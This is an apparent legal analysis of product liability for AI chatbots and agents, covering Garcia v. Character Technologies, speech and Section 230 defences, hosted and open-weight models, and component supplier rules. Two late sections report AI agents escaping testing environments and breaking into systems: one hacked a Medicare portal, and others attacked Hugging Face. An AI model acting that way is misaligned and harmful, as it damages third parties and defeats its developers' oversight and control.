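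The defendants asked Conway to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the app was a service. In May 2025 she refused to dismiss most of the claims. Florida's highest court considers the purpose of strict liability and decisions elsewhere before extending strict liability to something new, so she compared the rulings on games, social media and the Lyft app. She concluded that Character A.I. was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Conversations may have harmed Sewell, but Conway reasoned that the alleged design defects had made them possible.

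The distinction works well for age checks, because a court can ask whether the company should have kept a 14-year-old off the app without judging anything a Character wrote. It works less well for the human mannerisms, which the company chose but which reached Sewell as words. Conway's last step could also cover too much. Almost any harmful answer from a chatbot is possible only because of some decision about how to train or restrict it, so a claimant could describe nearly every complaint about content as a complaint about design. Conway did not have to say where design ends and content begins, since Garcia had alleged enough about design for the case to continue.

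Conway also let the negligence claim proceed, on grounds that did not depend on the app being a product. Under Florida law, a firm owes a duty of care if its conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others that the firm can control. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew of the dangers, and Conway held that they had created such a risk by releasing Character A.I. to the public.

### What the ruling settled

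On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would support a plausible claim. Conway therefore decided only that Garcia could look for evidence, not that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death. Her ruling rejects the argument that an app can never be a product under Florida law, but it does not bind other judges, and she could have reconsidered the point once she had evidence about how the app worked.

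Some rulings of this kind settle even less. McLaughlin's tentative ruling in *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023) let a strict liability claim over the Uber app proceed in California simply because the plaintiffs had alleged that the app was a product. She treated the allegation as a fact she had to accept for the moment and the plaintiffs would have to support later.

Lawyers disagree about how much *Garcia* establishes. Warnick sees it as confirmation that courts are extending the design-based approach from social media to AI. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), written for companies that might be sued, treats the question as still open. Arnold & Porter has the better reading of what one trial judge can decide at this stage, but other claimants can copy the way Garcia framed her complaint.

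An appeals court could have given a more authoritative answer. A defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal as soon as a judge refuses to dismiss a suit, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page on the case by the free-speech group FIRE. Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal early, and Conway refused. The case settled, along with others in four states, before any appeals court had reviewed it, according to scenarica's *The warning label*.

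### The social media cases

Conway borrowed much of her approach from litigation over social media. In 2023 a federal judge in California, hearing claims that several platforms had addicted children, examined each feature the plaintiffs complained about rather than deciding whether a whole platform was a product. She asked whether each feature was more like a physical good or more like ideas and content, and allowed some of the claims to proceed as product claims. In another 2023 case, *Jacobs v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, a California state judge thought Facebook was closer to a service because it connects its users, but did not consider whether its recommendation algorithms might be products.

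The first of these disputes to produce a large verdict was *K.G.M. v. Meta*, in which a young woman said that she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this had damaged her mental health. In March 2026 a California jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms negligently, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* recounts. The jury did not have to decide whether a platform is a product, because the judge overseeing the California cases had dismissed the strict product liability claims in 2023 and allowed negligence claims to continue. *The platform is the product* argues that California should now treat platforms as products.

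The judge in Los Angeles later refused to overturn the $6 million verdict (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta expects to win on appeal. The verdict suggests that even if a chatbot developer convinces a court that its model is not a product, a jury may still examine the design of its service under negligence law and award substantial damages.

The practical difference between a strict product liability claim and a negligence claim is smaller than it sounds, because most complaints about chatbots concern design or warnings, where strict liability is close to negligence. The distinction matters more in California, where *Barker* can require the manufacturer to justify its design.

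### The service and speech defences

Developers have two main arguments against treating a chatbot as a product. The first is that it is a service, and OpenAI's court filings describe ChatGPT as a software-based service (National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026)). The second is that a chatbot's outputs are dynamic and so do not suit product liability. Google argued this in May 2026, when it asked a court to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide (Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026)). Unlike a ladder, which is the same for everyone who climbs it, a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, partly in response to what that user has typed.

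This is a fair description of the answers but a less fair one of the model. Millions of people may use the same model with the same safeguards, and a claimant can object to those safeguards without treating each conversation as a separate product. The argument is stronger when the claimant has only one bad answer and cannot connect it to a general fault in the system.

The other argument is that a chatbot's output is speech. In its strongest version, the argument is that changing a chatbot's design often means changing what it will say, whereas the manufacturer of a drill might only add a guard. A jury that finds a chatbot's design defective may therefore, in effect, be condemning certain sentences. Strict liability would also be harsher than defamation law, under which a newspaper that falsely accuses someone of a crime is generally liable only if it was at fault. It would be odd to hold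 a developer liable for a mistaken answer about history or medicine when it had taken every reasonable care.

People harmed by an AI's false statements may have other claims, such as defamation, that do not require a court to decide whether the AI is a product. In July 2026 a court ordered Google to defend a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over statements that its AI had made about him (Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026)).

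The speech defence could protect developers from more claims than the service defence. Classifying a chatbot as a service defeats only strict liability claims. If its output is protected speech, the First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution might defeat negligence claims as well. The defendants in *Garcia* argued that the amendment barred all of the claims against them.

Conway accepted part of the argument. Although a chatbot has no constitutional rights of its own, she held that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, much as a beer seller had once been allowed to assert its customers' rights. But she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared Characters to people in video games and on social media, which the First Amendment protects, but she thought they had not explained why "words strung together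 by an LLM" are speech too. She drew on an opinion in which U.S. Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that an algorithm that carries out a person's decision to exclude a message might deserve more protection than an AI system that makes the choice itself.

FIRE calls this analysis "cursory", and it doesn't explain why a human must have chosen the words if the right belongs to the people who read them. A user who asks a chatbot to explain a political theory has much the same interest in the answer as someone who reads an explanation in a book. Developers also put much effort into deciding how their models should answer, so it would be wrong to assume that no human choice is involved. Conway left the defendants free to raise the issue again, but the settlement ended the case.

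Goldman was sceptical for a different reason. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he suggested that early victories like this one might give claimants false hope about the outcome, though he also thought such suits might destroy the AI industry.

More recent rulings on social media give claimants some support. In August 2026 a federal judge in California told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms which predict what a child will find interesting are not protected speech (Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*). Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* reports that the court in the K.G.M. case held that the Supreme Court's protection for content moderation did not answer "the very different question" of harm from a platform's design. But a chatbot is harder to separate from speech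 than a feed, because it writes sentences while a feed only selects and ranks posts.

The speech defence is weaker for agents, which can carry out tasks on a computer. If an agent deletes a company's files, the loss comes from what the agent did, not from someone believing what it wrote. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that suits by eight state attorneys general in October 2026 included complaints about agents committing computer crimes against their users' intentions. *Winter* gives a developer little help against such a claim.

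### Sharkey's test

In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey gives less weight to tangibility and argues that the scale of the risk should decide whether something is a product. A careless accountant can harm only a limited number of clients, but one flaw in a widely used model can harm many people at once. Traynor's reasons for holding the bottler liable in *Escola* also apply to the developer of such a model.

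Sharkey's test explains why a chatbot used by millions should count as a product even though it is intangible, and why a program written for one client might not. It also fits section 19 reasonably well, since how a thing is distributed already matters under its definition. But scale alone can't settle the question, because *Winter* would still protect the publisher of a bestselling book that misled a million readers. The test is a good reply to the claim that software is a service, but a court that adopted it would still have to address the claim that a chatbot's answers are speech.

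The test also would not single out developers that sell directly to consumers, because a model that reaches ten million people creates risk on the same scale whether it does so through the developer's own apps or other firms' apps.

### Section 230

Online companies have another defence, a 1996 federal statute known as Section 230. Under it, a provider of an online service cannot be treated as the publisher or speaker of information that came from someone else. This is why a person defamed in a Facebook post usually has to sue whoever wrote it. The protection does not cover information that the company helped to create.

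Section 230 usually does not protect a chatbot's answer, because the developer's own model generated it. Marcus's *Maybe Section 230 doesn’t shield AI companies from liability, after all* quotes a Senate hearing in which a senator reminded OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he had agreed in a podcast that Section 230 does not apply to generative AI.

Cases are harder when someone else supplied much of the content. A chatbot might quote a false statement from a website word for word, or a user might trick it into producing something its safeguards were meant to prevent. Reason quotes Goldman as suggesting that the law could come to treat the user and the model as "co-creators", a status with no clear precedent. A developer would have a better argument in these cases than when its model makes up an accusation in reply to an innocent question.

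Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, says that courts have rejected Section 230 for chatbots, while Arnold & Porter described its application as unsettled in February 2026. Claimants have the stronger argument when the model itself generated the harmful words. Meta has a stronger case for Section 230 protection than a chatbot developer does, because users wrote most of the content on its platforms, but even Meta has not persuaded the trial court in the K.G.M. case.

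Selling direct may make a small difference here. A company that builds its app on another firm's model could try to argue that the output came from the developer. A developer that runs its own chatbot cannot blame someone else for the output, but it could not have done so if its model ran in another company's app either, so it does not lose this argument by selling direct.

### Pending cases

More courts can now decide whether a chatbot is a product. In October 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argued that ChatGPT cannot be a product, and that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). One widow, who says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, has replied that the First Amendment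 does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Because her case concerns information from ChatGPT, it tests the limits of *Garcia* more directly than a complaint about missing age checks would.

Some seemingly relevant decisions concern procedure. The order that grouped several California suits as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (California Superior Court, 2026) did not determine that ChatGPT is a product. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg let a federal suit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide continue, rejecting the argument that it should give way to a parallel case in state court (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

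Whether an AI model is a product may depend on the state, because each state decides what counts as a product unless a statute settles the question. A developer could face strict liability for a chatbot in Florida and only negligence claims for the same chatbot in a neighbouring state.

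## Whether the model is sold: hosted, free, open and internal use

Even if an AI model is a product, product liability applies only to a business that sells it or distributes it commercially. This requirement is rarely a problem for cars, because the maker hands over the car and somebody pays for it. But most people who use a chatbot never receive the model. They have hosted access, which means the model runs on the developer's or a cloud firm's computers and users send it messages over the internet. Many users pay nothing. Some developers publish a model's trained parameters, or "weights", for anyone to download, and other models are used only inside the company that made them.

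### What counts as distributing a product

The Third Restatement covers businesses that sell or "otherwise distribute" products, and section 20 defines both terms. A firm sells a product when it transfers ownership commercially. It "otherwise distributes" a product when it provides the product in a commercial transaction other than a sale, whether for the recipient's own use or as a step towards someone else's. This includes firms that lease goods or hand them out to promote them or some other part of their business. If a firm supplies a product and a service together, the product alone can meet either definition.

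Courts had reached similar results earlier. In *Price v. Shell Oil Co.* (1970), Shell had leased a fuel truck to an airline, and a mechanic fell when the truck's ladder gave way. The California Supreme Court held that businesses that lease goods are strictly liable, just as sellers are. In *Garcia v. Halsett* (1970), a California appeals court applied the same rule to the owner of a self-service laundry after a washing machine injured a customer, who had only a licence to use the machine on the owner's premises. In *McKisson v. Sales Affiliates* (1967), the Supreme Court of Texas treated a company that gave away a sample in the hope of later sales as if it had sold the sample.

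Under the commentary to section 20, a car dealer who lends a customer a defective car for a test drive is strictly liable, because the dealer sells cars like it. But a bowling alley is not strictly liable for the balls it provides without a separate charge, because its customers came to bowl.

### Hosted access, paid and free

A chatbot subscriber is much like the laundry's customer, since both pay to use a machine that stays with its owner. The developer has a weaker defence than the laundry owner had, because it also built the machine. The developer may call the arrangement a licence in its contract, but the court in *Greenman* had already refused to let the details of a sale decide a tort claim.

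The developer would do better to argue that it provides a service. In *Ontiveros v. 24 Hour Fitness* (2008), a California appeals court refused to hold a gym strictly liable for an injury on an exercise machine, because the member had mainly paid for fitness services. But a chatbot subscriber pays for little except the use of the model, so the laundry is the closer comparison.

Free access makes only a limited difference to liability. A free chatbot often works as a sample of the paid version. If advertising funds it, the developer is providing it to make money, which fits section 20's reference to promoting another commercial activity. A federal judge has allowed some product liability claims to proceed against social media platforms that children use without paying. Payment matters more in India, whose consumer statute excludes free services.

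The hardest case involving a free model is an AI feature added to something else, such as an assistant on a shop's website. The shop can reasonably compare the assistant to the bowling ball. A developer that puts its own model into its own search engine has a weaker argument, because people go to a search engine for answers and the model supplies them.

A developer can distribute a model without selling it directly to consumers. Supplying hosted access to an app maker is also distribution, because it is a step towards the public using the model.

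### When the defect has to exist

The claimant normally has to show that the product was defective when it left the defendant's control. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a standard California jury instruction that asks whether a safer design was feasible "at the time of manufacture". These rules protect a manufacturer from blame for what happens to its product later. A hosted model never leaves the developer's control, so a court has to decide which date to use.

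Suppose a developer releases a model on March 1. On May 1 its staff discover that the model gives dangerous advice to suicidal users. They have a fix ready by May 10 but do not install it until June 1. On May 20 the model's advice leads a user to harm himself. If the court judges the design as of March 1, the developer can argue that nobody yet knew of a safer one, even though it had one ready by the time the user was harmed.

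An update can also make a safe model dangerous. If a user subscribes in January and the update comes in April, a court that considered only the model's condition in January would find no defect, although the developer created the danger.

Using the date of the harmful conversation gives a sensible result in both examples. It also fits section 20, because the developer provides the model again each time someone uses it. The European Union's new product liability directive has a similar rule for manufacturers that keep control of a product.

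This would be stricter than the usual rule for physical goods. A manufacturer that discovers a danger after selling a product may have to warn its customers, but under the Third Restatement it usually does not have to recall the product unless the government orders it to. A developer that leaves a known fault in a hosted model keeps supplying the faulty version to everyone who logs in. It will also struggle to blame the fault on a later alteration, unless a customer has trained the model further.

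Some failures of control are unrelated to the model's design. For example, Ramakrishnan points out that a developer's staff might not notice someone misusing a hosted model. A better design might not have prevented that, so the natural claim is that the staff were negligent.

The developer also keeps most of the evidence. Someone hurt by a drill usually still has the drill, but a chatbot user may have only a copy of the conversation. The developer may have replaced the model by the next day, and its own logs may be the only record of which version was running.

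Hosting a model gives its developer the power to change it and control of the evidence. A developer can have both even when its model runs inside another company's app, so neither depends on selling directly to consumers.

### Open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up much of this control. It cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded, so it makes sense to judge the model as it was at release. It is harder to say whether giving the weights away counts as commercial distribution.

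Ramakrishnan thinks product liability for an open model depends on why the developer published it. He gives the hypothetical example of a teenager who downloads an open model, which then persuades him to harm himself. If the developer published the model for commercial advantage, Ramakrishnan thinks product liability arguably applies. The developer might, for example, want to increase demand for something else it sells, much as free games can help sell consoles. If the developer had no commercial motive, he thinks product liability almost certainly does not apply.

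A court could extend product liability to commercially motivated releases without changing the law much. Section 20 already covers products that a firm provides to promote its business, and the Texas decision on samples supports this approach. The claimant would still need evidence of the motive, which the company's statements to investors might provide.

Releases without a commercial motive are harder cases. Ramakrishnan warns that if courts held the developer liable, they might also have to hold liable a hobbyist who put the model into a free app, because everyone in a chain of distribution can be liable. Courts could make an exception for the hobbyist, but Ramakrishnan thinks many such exceptions would make the law unpredictable.

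That worry seems overstated where the developer is an AI company. A court could hold the company liable but not the hobbyist, because the hobbyist is not in the business of supplying models. But the court could not hold a university laboratory liable for a model it published purely for research without abandoning the business requirement.

Open release also makes it harder to prove who caused the harm. After a cyberattack, the victim may be unable to show which open model the attacker used, whereas a hosted model can leave logs. Ramakrishnan argues that this difficulty gives developers an incentive to choose the riskier kind of release. Negligence law partly offsets that incentive, because a court can treat the decision to publish the model as careless in itself.

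### Private access and stolen weights

Developers sometimes give a model only to selected organisations. Ramakrishnan mentions that Anthropic decided not to release one of its models to the public in 2026. An organisation that pays to use such a model in its own work is a customer, and it should not matter that there are few others, just as a company that builds only three cranes a year is still in the business of selling cranes.

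The developer has a better defence if the organisation receives the model only to test it. In *Armstrong Rubber Co. v. Urquidez* (1978), a tyre company supplied tyres to a testing firm, and a driver died when one blew out. The Supreme Court of Texas refused to apply strict liability because the tyre had never been released to the consuming public. Ramakrishnan concludes that strict liability also would not apply if a developer gave its model to an outside tester without proper checks, and someone working for the tester stole it and used it to hurt people.

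He also considers weights stolen from the developer's own computers or in transit to a government laboratory. As an example of such transport, he cites a report that OpenAI representatives took the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases, with armed security.

Courts could not easily extend product liability to harm done with a stolen model. The developer did not supply the model to the thief, and the victim's complaint is about the developer's poor security, which would be just as dangerous even if the model worked perfectly. Negligence fits better, and Ramakrishnan cites *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which Florida's highest court held that an organisation holding anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it to kill people.

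### Use inside the developer's own company

A developer can also cause harm with a model it never gives to anyone. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer using a model as a sales agent, which visits online message boards to persuade people to buy access to the company's other chatbots. In one conversation, the agent encourages a man's delusions about his brother, and the man then attacks his brother. Ramakrishnan thinks the developer clearly has not distributed the sales agent, so the brother would have to sue for negligence.

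That example is less clear than he suggests. The man did use the model, in the sense that he talked with it, and the developer gave him access to it to promote its business. A court could compare that to a free sample. The developer would reply that it was only using the model to sell something else, as a shop uses a salesman.

The argument is much stronger when a model harms someone during training or testing. As Ramakrishnan notes, courts that extended product liability to leases were still dealing with businesses in a chain of distribution. A model in training is not in one. If a carmaker's engineer hits a pedestrian while testing a prototype, the pedestrian can sue over the driving or how the company ran the test, but the company has not yet put the car on the market.

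The obstacle to a product liability claim over a training accident is that nobody has received the product. The victim does not have to be the buyer. In *Benavides*, Tesla had sold the car to McGee, and neither victim had bought anything from Tesla.

### The Medicare breach

On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and was assigned to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then hacked into Medicare's statistics service and retrieved public and non-public data.

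OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of past training and evaluation runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for public tip-offs. OpenAI explained that the model had found a way to run commands on the server without a password. The model had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records or deleted anything.

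OpenAI confirmed in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that the unauthorised access took place "during internal training and evaluation". The model was for internal use only, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

On those facts, American product liability law would give Services Australia no claim, because OpenAI had not supplied the agent to anyone. If a paying customer had been using a public OpenAI agent when it did the same thing, Services Australia would have been a bystander harmed by a product on the market. It might still struggle to recover anything, because product liability covers harm to people and property, and most of its loss was probably the cost of investigating and securing the system.

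Negligence is a better fit. Australian law treats a risk as foreseeable unless it is far-fetched or fanciful, and a defendant need only have been able to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue from these principles in *Law at the Speed of AI* that a firm cannot use its agent's unpredictability as an excuse. This is persuasive for an agent with hacking skills and internet access. OpenAI might answer that less was known in June, before the larger incidents. Services Australia would also be claiming for a mainly financial loss, which negligence law compensates less readily than physical harm.

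A criminal case would be harder. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie explains that an AI agent cannot legally have intent or knowledge. For an offence such as unauthorised access to restricted data, prosecutors would have to prove that the person or company that deployed the agent had the necessary intent or knowledge. Hattie thinks that will be very difficult if the agent did something its operator didn't direct or foresee. The Australian government now plans a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

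### People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over similar conduct. The main incident in his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is a July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. Bonta alleges that hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the public internet and attacked the company for about two and a half days. OpenAI had left out or removed safeguards for its experiments, and says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

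According to the complaint, OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped their testing environment. The company has admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint mentions attacks on foreign government databases that hold health information, but its introduction does not name Australia. The state still has to prove the allegations that OpenAI disputes.

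Bonta brought the case under two California statutes, neither of which requires the state to show that OpenAI sold a defective product. One prohibits unfair competition, including misleading business practices, and the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models. The other lets public officials act against a public nuisance, which is roughly an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares. Bonta calls OpenAI such a nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

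The nuisance claim has one advantage over earlier claims against manufacturers. In 2021 the Supreme Court of Oklahoma overturned a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly because a manufacturer does not normally control its products after selling them. OpenAI could not easily argue that it lacked control over agents running in its own tests. It had not supplied these models to anyone, which keeps the case outside product liability but helps the state's nuisance claim.

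OpenAI can still argue that an attack on one company does not interfere with a right of the general public. The state answers that similar attacks could reach any computer connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. That answer is more convincing after several incidents than it would be after one.

The suit seeks penalties and court orders, not damages for the companies and agencies that OpenAI's agents attacked. Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim to recover its losses, most likely for negligence or under computer intrusion laws.

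## App makers, cloud platforms and app stores between developer and user

Most models that reach the public pass through at least one other firm. Character A.I., for example, reached many users through app stores and ran on computing power its maker rented from Google.

Some of these firms deliver a finished product to the user, as a shop does. Others build the developer's model into their own product. The developer is then a component supplier, like a company that makes brakes for someone else's car, and is liable for less than the maker of the whole product.

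| Route to the user | Who makes the finished product | Who else might count as a seller | Developer's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own website | Developer | Nobody | Manufacturer and seller |
| Developer's app in an app store | Developer | App store | Manufacturer |
| Model in a cloud marketplace | Developer, or a customer that builds on the model | Cloud company | Manufacturer or component supplier |
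| Another firm's app | App maker | App store or cloud company | Component supplier |
| Fine-tuned version | Firm that fine-tuned it | Any platform that offers it | Usually component supplier |

A cloud marketplace is a catalogue of models from various developers that businesses can run on the cloud company's computers. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a smaller set of examples, to suit it to a particular job.

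A school that hands out laptops is an intermediary, but it is not an app maker or in the business of selling laptops. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports a product liability suit by a North Carolina couple who say that Google's Gemini, on a Chromebook from their 13-year-old daughter's school, coached her in planning suicide. If the allegations are right, Google supplied the finished product, and the school's involvement does not make Gemini a component.

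### The Amazon cases

Courts have said little about whether an app store or cloud marketplace is a seller, but they have often decided whether Amazon is one. Amazon sells some goods it owns, but outside merchants make about 60 percent of the sales on its website, and many of them are hard to find when a product injures someone.

Angela Bolger bought a replacement laptop battery on Amazon from Lenoge, a Hong Kong company selling under the name E-Life. She said it exploded several months later and burned her severely. Lenoge never appeared in court. Amazon argued that it had provided a service to Lenoge and sold nothing to Bolger.

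The California Court of Appeal rejected that argument in *Bolger v. Amazon.com, LLC* (2020). Amazon had stored the battery, taken Bolger's money, kept about 40 percent in fees and shipped the battery in its own packaging. It had also let Lenoge contact her only through its website. The court did not think it mattered that Amazon had never owned the battery, because California courts had already applied strict liability to a middleman that never owned or handled a defective fuse. The court also found that every reason for holding the dealer liable in *Vandermark* applied to Amazon, which might, for example, be the only firm Bolger could reach.

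In *Loomis v. Amazon.com* (2021), reproduced in Dolan Law Firm's *Amazon Product Liability Case California* (2024), another California appeals court extended this reasoning beyond goods from Amazon's warehouses. Loomis had bought a hoverboard that the merchant shipped directly to her. But Amazon had dealt with the customer, taken the order, passed it to the merchant, collected the money and kept a percentage. The court considered these the acts of a retailer or distributor, and contrasted them with those of a shopping mall, which usually charges its shops a fixed rent and takes no part in individual sales.

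*Loomis* also offers claimants an alternative for businesses that do not resemble a traditional shop. A firm can be strictly liable if

- it benefited financially from its activities and from the sale of the product
- its role was necessary to bring that product to consumers
- it had control over, or could substantially influence, how the product was made or distributed

Amazon received $110,645.92 from sales of the merchant's hoverboards in about three months and could demand safety certificates before listing a product. The court thought this was enough to send the question to trial.

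Other courts have asked who owned the product. In *Erie Insurance Company v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2019), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied Maryland law to a headlamp that had allegedly set fire to a house, causing more than $300,000 in damage. Amazon had stored and packed the headlamp, but the merchant still owned it. The court held that a seller is someone who transfers title (legal ownership) for a price, so Amazon was not the seller. It compared Amazon to an auctioneer and thought Amazon's services mattered no more than those of UPS, which had delivered the parcel.

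The Texas Supreme Court reached the same result by five votes to two in *Amazon.com, Incorporated v. Morgan McMillan* (2021). A 19-month-old girl had swallowed a battery from a remote control that her father bought on Amazon. The merchant had an address in China and did not respond to the suit. The majority held that when a product reaches the consumer through a sale, only firms that gave up title to it somewhere along the chain are sellers. Hosting the listing, advertising the product, processing payment and shipping did not together amount to a sale. According to Goldman's *Texas Supreme Court Says Amazon Isn’t the Seller of Marketplace Items*, the dissenters gave more weight to Amazon's control of the whole transaction.

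The title test is easier to apply and lets a firm know in advance whether it is a seller. But it also lets a platform avoid liability through the wording of its contracts, which the California Supreme Court tried to prevent in *Greenman* and *Vandermark*. The California test fits those decisions better, though it leaves many kinds of middlemen unsure whether they are liable.

### App stores and cloud marketplaces

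Suppose a user buys a chatbot subscription through an app store, which takes the order, charges the user's card and keeps a percentage. The same acts counted against Amazon in *Loomis*. If the store also reviews apps and can remove them, it has some influence over their safety. A California court could well treat the store as a seller, provided the court first accepts that the app is a product.

The claim would be weaker if the user had downloaded the app for free and subscribed on the developer's website, because the store might then have earned nothing from that user. The store would be more like the mall in *Loomis*, although a claimant could argue that free apps attract customers to the store.

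An app store would probably win a product liability suit in Texas. The majority in *McMillan* treated leases and free samples separately from sales, but found that the liable firm had at least held title to the product in those cases too. The developer of a hosted chatbot keeps the model and lets people use it, as a rental company does with scaffolding, but an app store ordinarily owns neither the app nor the model.

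A cloud marketplace is a closer case because the cloud company may run the model on its own machines, bill customers and decide which models to offer, which would make its role resemble Amazon's in *Bolger*. Under the Texas test, a claimant could point out that the cloud company owns the computers, but the alleged defect would be in the model. The answer might change if the cloud company had bought the right to supply the model on its own terms, because a court would then have to decide whether a licence can take the place of title, which *McMillan* does not settle.

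Section 230 is another possible defence for app stores. It did not help Amazon in *Bolger* or *Erie*, because those claims concerned Amazon's role in selling a physical object, not in publishing someone else's words. An app store can argue that an app is itself information from someone else. A federal judge in California accepted a Section 230 defence in a suit accusing Google of falsely advertising its Play Store as safe while allowing cryptocurrency scams, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. The ruling does not show how a strict liability claim would end, because the plaintiffs sued over advertising and could amend their complaint.

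The developer is liable as the app's manufacturer whether or not the store is liable too. The store's liability matters most to a user whose chatbot came from a small foreign company that, like Lenoge, never appears in court.

### The component supplier rule

When another firm builds the model into its own app, the developer has a better defence. Section 5 of the Third Restatement makes a component supplier liable for harm from the finished product in two situations. The first is when a defect in the component itself causes the harm. The second is when the supplier took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design, and a defect created by that integration causes the harm.

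The Tennessee Supreme Court's *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001) shows why the distinction matters. McArthur Davis worked on a line of metal presses at a microwave oven factory in Memphis. Komatsu made the presses, and another company, Orii, designed the line's layout to the factory owner's specifications. Each press had a light curtain, which stopped the line if anything broke its infrared beam. A robot blocked the beam on the last press, so the line could run only with that curtain switched off. When Davis reached in to remove scrap, a colleague restarted the line and the press crushed Davis's hand.

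Davis's expert criticised the line but not the press on its own. A federal trial judge had ruled for Komatsu, and an appeals court asked the Tennessee Supreme Court whether the state recognised a special rule for component suppliers. The Tennessee court said it did and adopted section 5. According to the official commentary, a supplier should not have to examine products it had no role in developing, because it would need enough expertise to second-guess the firm already responsible for them.

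According to the commentary, a supplier can participate substantially by designing a component specifically for the finished product, helping change the product so that the component fits, or playing a large role in choosing which component to use. Building a part to the customer's specifications is not enough, and neither is technical service or advice alone.

Suppose a developer's model powers another company's app for managing medicines. If the model confuses two common drugs whenever anyone asks about them, the fault is in the component, and the developer may be liable. If the app sends the model another patient's records, the fault is the app maker's. The developer could still be liable for such an integration fault if its engineers helped design how the app handles records. Answering a few questions about how to connect to the model would not make it liable.

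California treats the component parts rule as a defence for suppliers. Justia's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*, a standard jury instruction with notes, quotes the state's highest court stating a rule much like section 5.

### Google and Character A.I.

*Garcia* is the best-known attempt to use this rule against a company that supported another company's chatbot. Megan Garcia alleged that the founders of Character Technologies had developed a language model called LaMDA while working at Google. In 2021 Google refused to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies, but encouraged the founders to keep working on the technology. They left that November to start Character Technologies. In May 2023 Google agreed to supply the company with cloud services, including specialised processors, and received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024 Google paid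 $2.7 billion in a deal that included a licence to the company's model, and rehired the founders.

Google argued that Garcia had not identified any proprietary Google component in the app, or shown that Google had substantially participated in integrating one. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida agreed in part, finding that Google had not supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology that Google had made public. Judge Conway compared this to an earlier case in which a brand-name drug company was not a supplier to generic drug makers that had copied its label.

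But Garcia also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the underlying model was first built at Google. Conway held that these allegations were enough to describe a component supplied by Google. She also held that Garcia adequately alleged substantial participation by Google, based on the claim that the app could not have existed without its processors and cloud infrastructure. Garcia alleged that the defect was the model's human-like manner, which led Sewell to read too much into its messages.

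The reasoning about cloud services is the weakest part of the ruling. A company can depend entirely on rented computers whose owner has no say in the design of the company's product. Conway cited a case in which a seat manufacturer had designed seats with a carmaker and still had not substantially participated in integrating them. Garcia's allegations about the origin of the model were stronger because they connected Google to what had allegedly caused the harm.

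Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. That claim required actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, which strict liability does not. Garcia relied on internal Google research into the dangers of its models. Conway stressed that Google had adapted its services to Character Technologies' needs, unlike a social network that offers everyone the same account.

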